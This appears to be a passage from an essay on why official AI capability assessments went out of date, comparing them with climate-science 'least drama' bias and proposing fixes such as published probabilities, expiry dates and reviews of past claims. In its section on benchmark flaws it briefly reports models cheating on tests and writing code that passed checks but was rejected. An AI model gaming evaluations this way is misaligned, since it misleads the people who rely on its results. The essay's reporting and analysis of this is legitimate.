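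Readers of the METR report also disagreed about its implications. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their responses. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and many others were sceptical. Anyone writing a fast assessment would still have had to decide how to handle such wide disagreement.

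People who forecast alone or for a score still often underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and nearly everyone underestimated its progress in mathematics. Consensus therefore can't be the main reason that the AI limits described in the reports went out of date, though it may explain why the reports gave so few numbers.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Climate science offers a theory of how assessments might become too cautious. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and calm, which alarming results seem to threaten, so they demand more evidence for alarming results than for dull ones.

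The best evidence comes from sea levels. In its 2001 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year, more than 50% faster. Arctic sea ice also melted faster in summer than climate models had predicted.

The IPCC's 2007 estimate of sea-level rise shows how a group might arrive at such an error. Before the report, researchers had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models implied. The report's writers assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its recent rate, though they could have used the models with a warning, published several rough estimates, or described their figure as a lower bound. Their assumption gave a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, while some individual scientists soon afterwards estimated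 as much as two metres. Several of the writers told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgment possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues think the case suggests that the bias is stronger in groups, but they call for more research.

They also describe what can happen to scientists who sound a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was right, but the winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would wait for "a complete story" before its next press release. A comparable hole opened in 2011.

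The temperature record is the main evidence against a general bias. Between 1990 and 2006 the world warmed by 0.33°C, which was in the upper part of the IPCC's projected range. Temperature projections in the IPCC's second, third and fourth reports broadly matched what happened, while those in the first report were too high. The theory should apply to temperature at least as much as to sea level, since temperature is the most politically charged number in the subject. A simpler explanation for the difference is that scientists understood the warming of the air better than the movement of ice.

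Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had few cases to examine and that each error may have several causes. Their evidence makes the bias plausible, particularly where scientists leave out an effect because they can't calculate it well, but doesn't establish how large the bias is.

### What carries over to AI

The International AI Safety Report shares several features with climate assessments. Reporting what "most experts agree" on favours claims that few people would dispute, and a warning about a new ability is disputable almost by definition. Some of the national nominees who comment on the drafts may not want their government to look unprepared. The writers also have good reason to fear raising a false alarm. If they had announced in 2024 that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem, most of their colleagues would have thought them foolish.

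The main difference is who controls the text. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while Bengio makes the final decisions on the AI report, so political pressure can explain less there. But the mechanism that Brysse and colleagues propose could still apply, because it comes from scientists' own values and would operate without government review.

Bengio's late note on o3 is the closest thing in the reports to a test of whether consensus slows assessments. Writing under his own name, he leaned towards continued or faster progress, while the main text treated every speed as possible. This fits the idea that a group is more cautious than an individual. But Bengio had also seen o3's results, which the main text did not cover, and they might have changed the whole group's view just as much.

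The direction of the reports' errors gives another hint. The interim report worded its finding on biology, an alarming subject, too reassuringly, while the early editions overstated AI's abilities in forecasting and programming, where such claims frighten few people. The theory predicts this pattern, but three statements are far too few to establish it. The interim report's warning that future biological threats were hard to rule out also fits the theory poorly, since less dramatic wording was available.

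Unlike oil companies, which gain when people underestimate climate change, AI companies can gain when people overestimate AI. AI assessors therefore have more reason than climate assessors to distrust dramatic claims, especially from the company selling the product.

### The case for caution

Flaws in benchmarks give assessors another reason to wait. Models have cheated on tests, been trained on the questions, and written code that passed software checks but that maintainers then rejected. Even without these problems, an official would have been wrong to treat a high RE-Bench score as proof that AI could do a researcher's job. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback and seldom require a model to do several things at once, unlike research on a real program with millions of lines of code.

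An assessment also needs governments' trust to be useful. *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) describes both sides of the argument in climate science. Some worry that scientists who stay quiet leave society unprepared, while others worry that scientists who raise false alarms lose their credibility. One false alarm from an international panel could give governments an excuse to ignore later warnings for years.

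But an assessor can also lose trust by missing advances. A minister who had relied on the 2025 edition's list of what AI could not do would have had reason to doubt the next edition's list after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This loss of trust may be less visible, since newspapers rarely attack scientists for failing to give a warning.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who contributed to the reports, make a broader argument for patience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and adopting those products. Each step has its own speed, and adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production around it. Safety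 rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, governments usually have more time than benchmark scores suggest.

Evidence on whether high test scores translate into practical usefulness is mixed. In early 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, even though models already had impressive scores. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue rose 4.8-fold during 2025, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but it doesn't measure how much more they get done.

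The argument that adoption will be slow is strongest where AI has to change a whole hospital or ministry. It is weak for hacking, where one capable attacker is enough, and for mathematics, where one proof settles a question for everybody. It also doesn't justify an out-of-date list of what AI can do, because an official who plans for slow adoption may still need to know what the technology can do today.

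### Three possible repairs

The writers could ask each contributor privately for the chance that AI will pass a given limit by a given date, then publish the median and the spread. The tournament suggests that the median would be more accurate than most individual answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent forecasting tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away, a range that suits a yearly report, and recording who was right. Grace and colleagues' results are a reason to ask each question in more than one way.

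A poll would not have rescued the reports on mathematics, because the experts would have given numbers that were far too low. Even so, a low number can be more useful than none. Suppose that failing to prepare for a danger costs M and preparing for one that never comes costs F. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability p satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

If M is 20 times F, the threshold is about 4.8%. For a danger with the same forecasts as olympiad gold, a government using the specialists' 8.6% would have prepared, while one using the superforecasters' 2.3% would not. A government can't make this calculation if it has only a statement that AI "cannot" do something.

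Stating probabilities also partly protects experts from the charge of raising false alarms. If they give ten separate dangers a 10% chance each, they should expect about nine not to happen. Readers would need to see the whole record to appreciate this, since newspapers would probably report each danger that didn't happen as a failed prediction.

Each limit could come with an expiry date, after which readers should check it again. For software, the writers could calculate the date from the trend in time horizons, but for housework they would have to use their judgment. The dates could mislead some officials, who might treat an unexpired claim as guaranteed.

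It would help to state in advance what result would overturn each claim. For example, anyone could easily check "AI cannot develop entirely novel ideas, and a solution to a well-known open problem would change this". The writers would also have to decide what they mean by words such as "useful" and "reliably", which may be the greater benefit.

The easiest fix is for each edition to list the limits the previous one described and report what happened to them. Brysse and colleagues endorse the same idea for climate projections, quoting the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.'s statement that published projections "should not be forgotten".

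Lifland and Kokotajlo's review shows how this could work. They listed every numerical prediction and its outcome in a public spreadsheet, and noted where an error in one of their own graphs changed the result. The time horizon of AI agents was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published graph, but 1.04 times the pace predicted by the curve they considered correct. The estimate of overall progress also depended on how they averaged the predictions. It was 58–66% of the scenario's pace when they grouped predictions by category, and 75% or 84% when they counted each one separately. They preferred the less favorable figure, but others who assess their own predictions could choose the more favorable one, so an outside reviewer would be safer for a report that governments rely on.

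A review would have been especially useful in the 2026 edition, which could have explained why the report dropped its entry on novel ideas and later restored it in a narrower form, and why it raised its standard for avoiding false statements.
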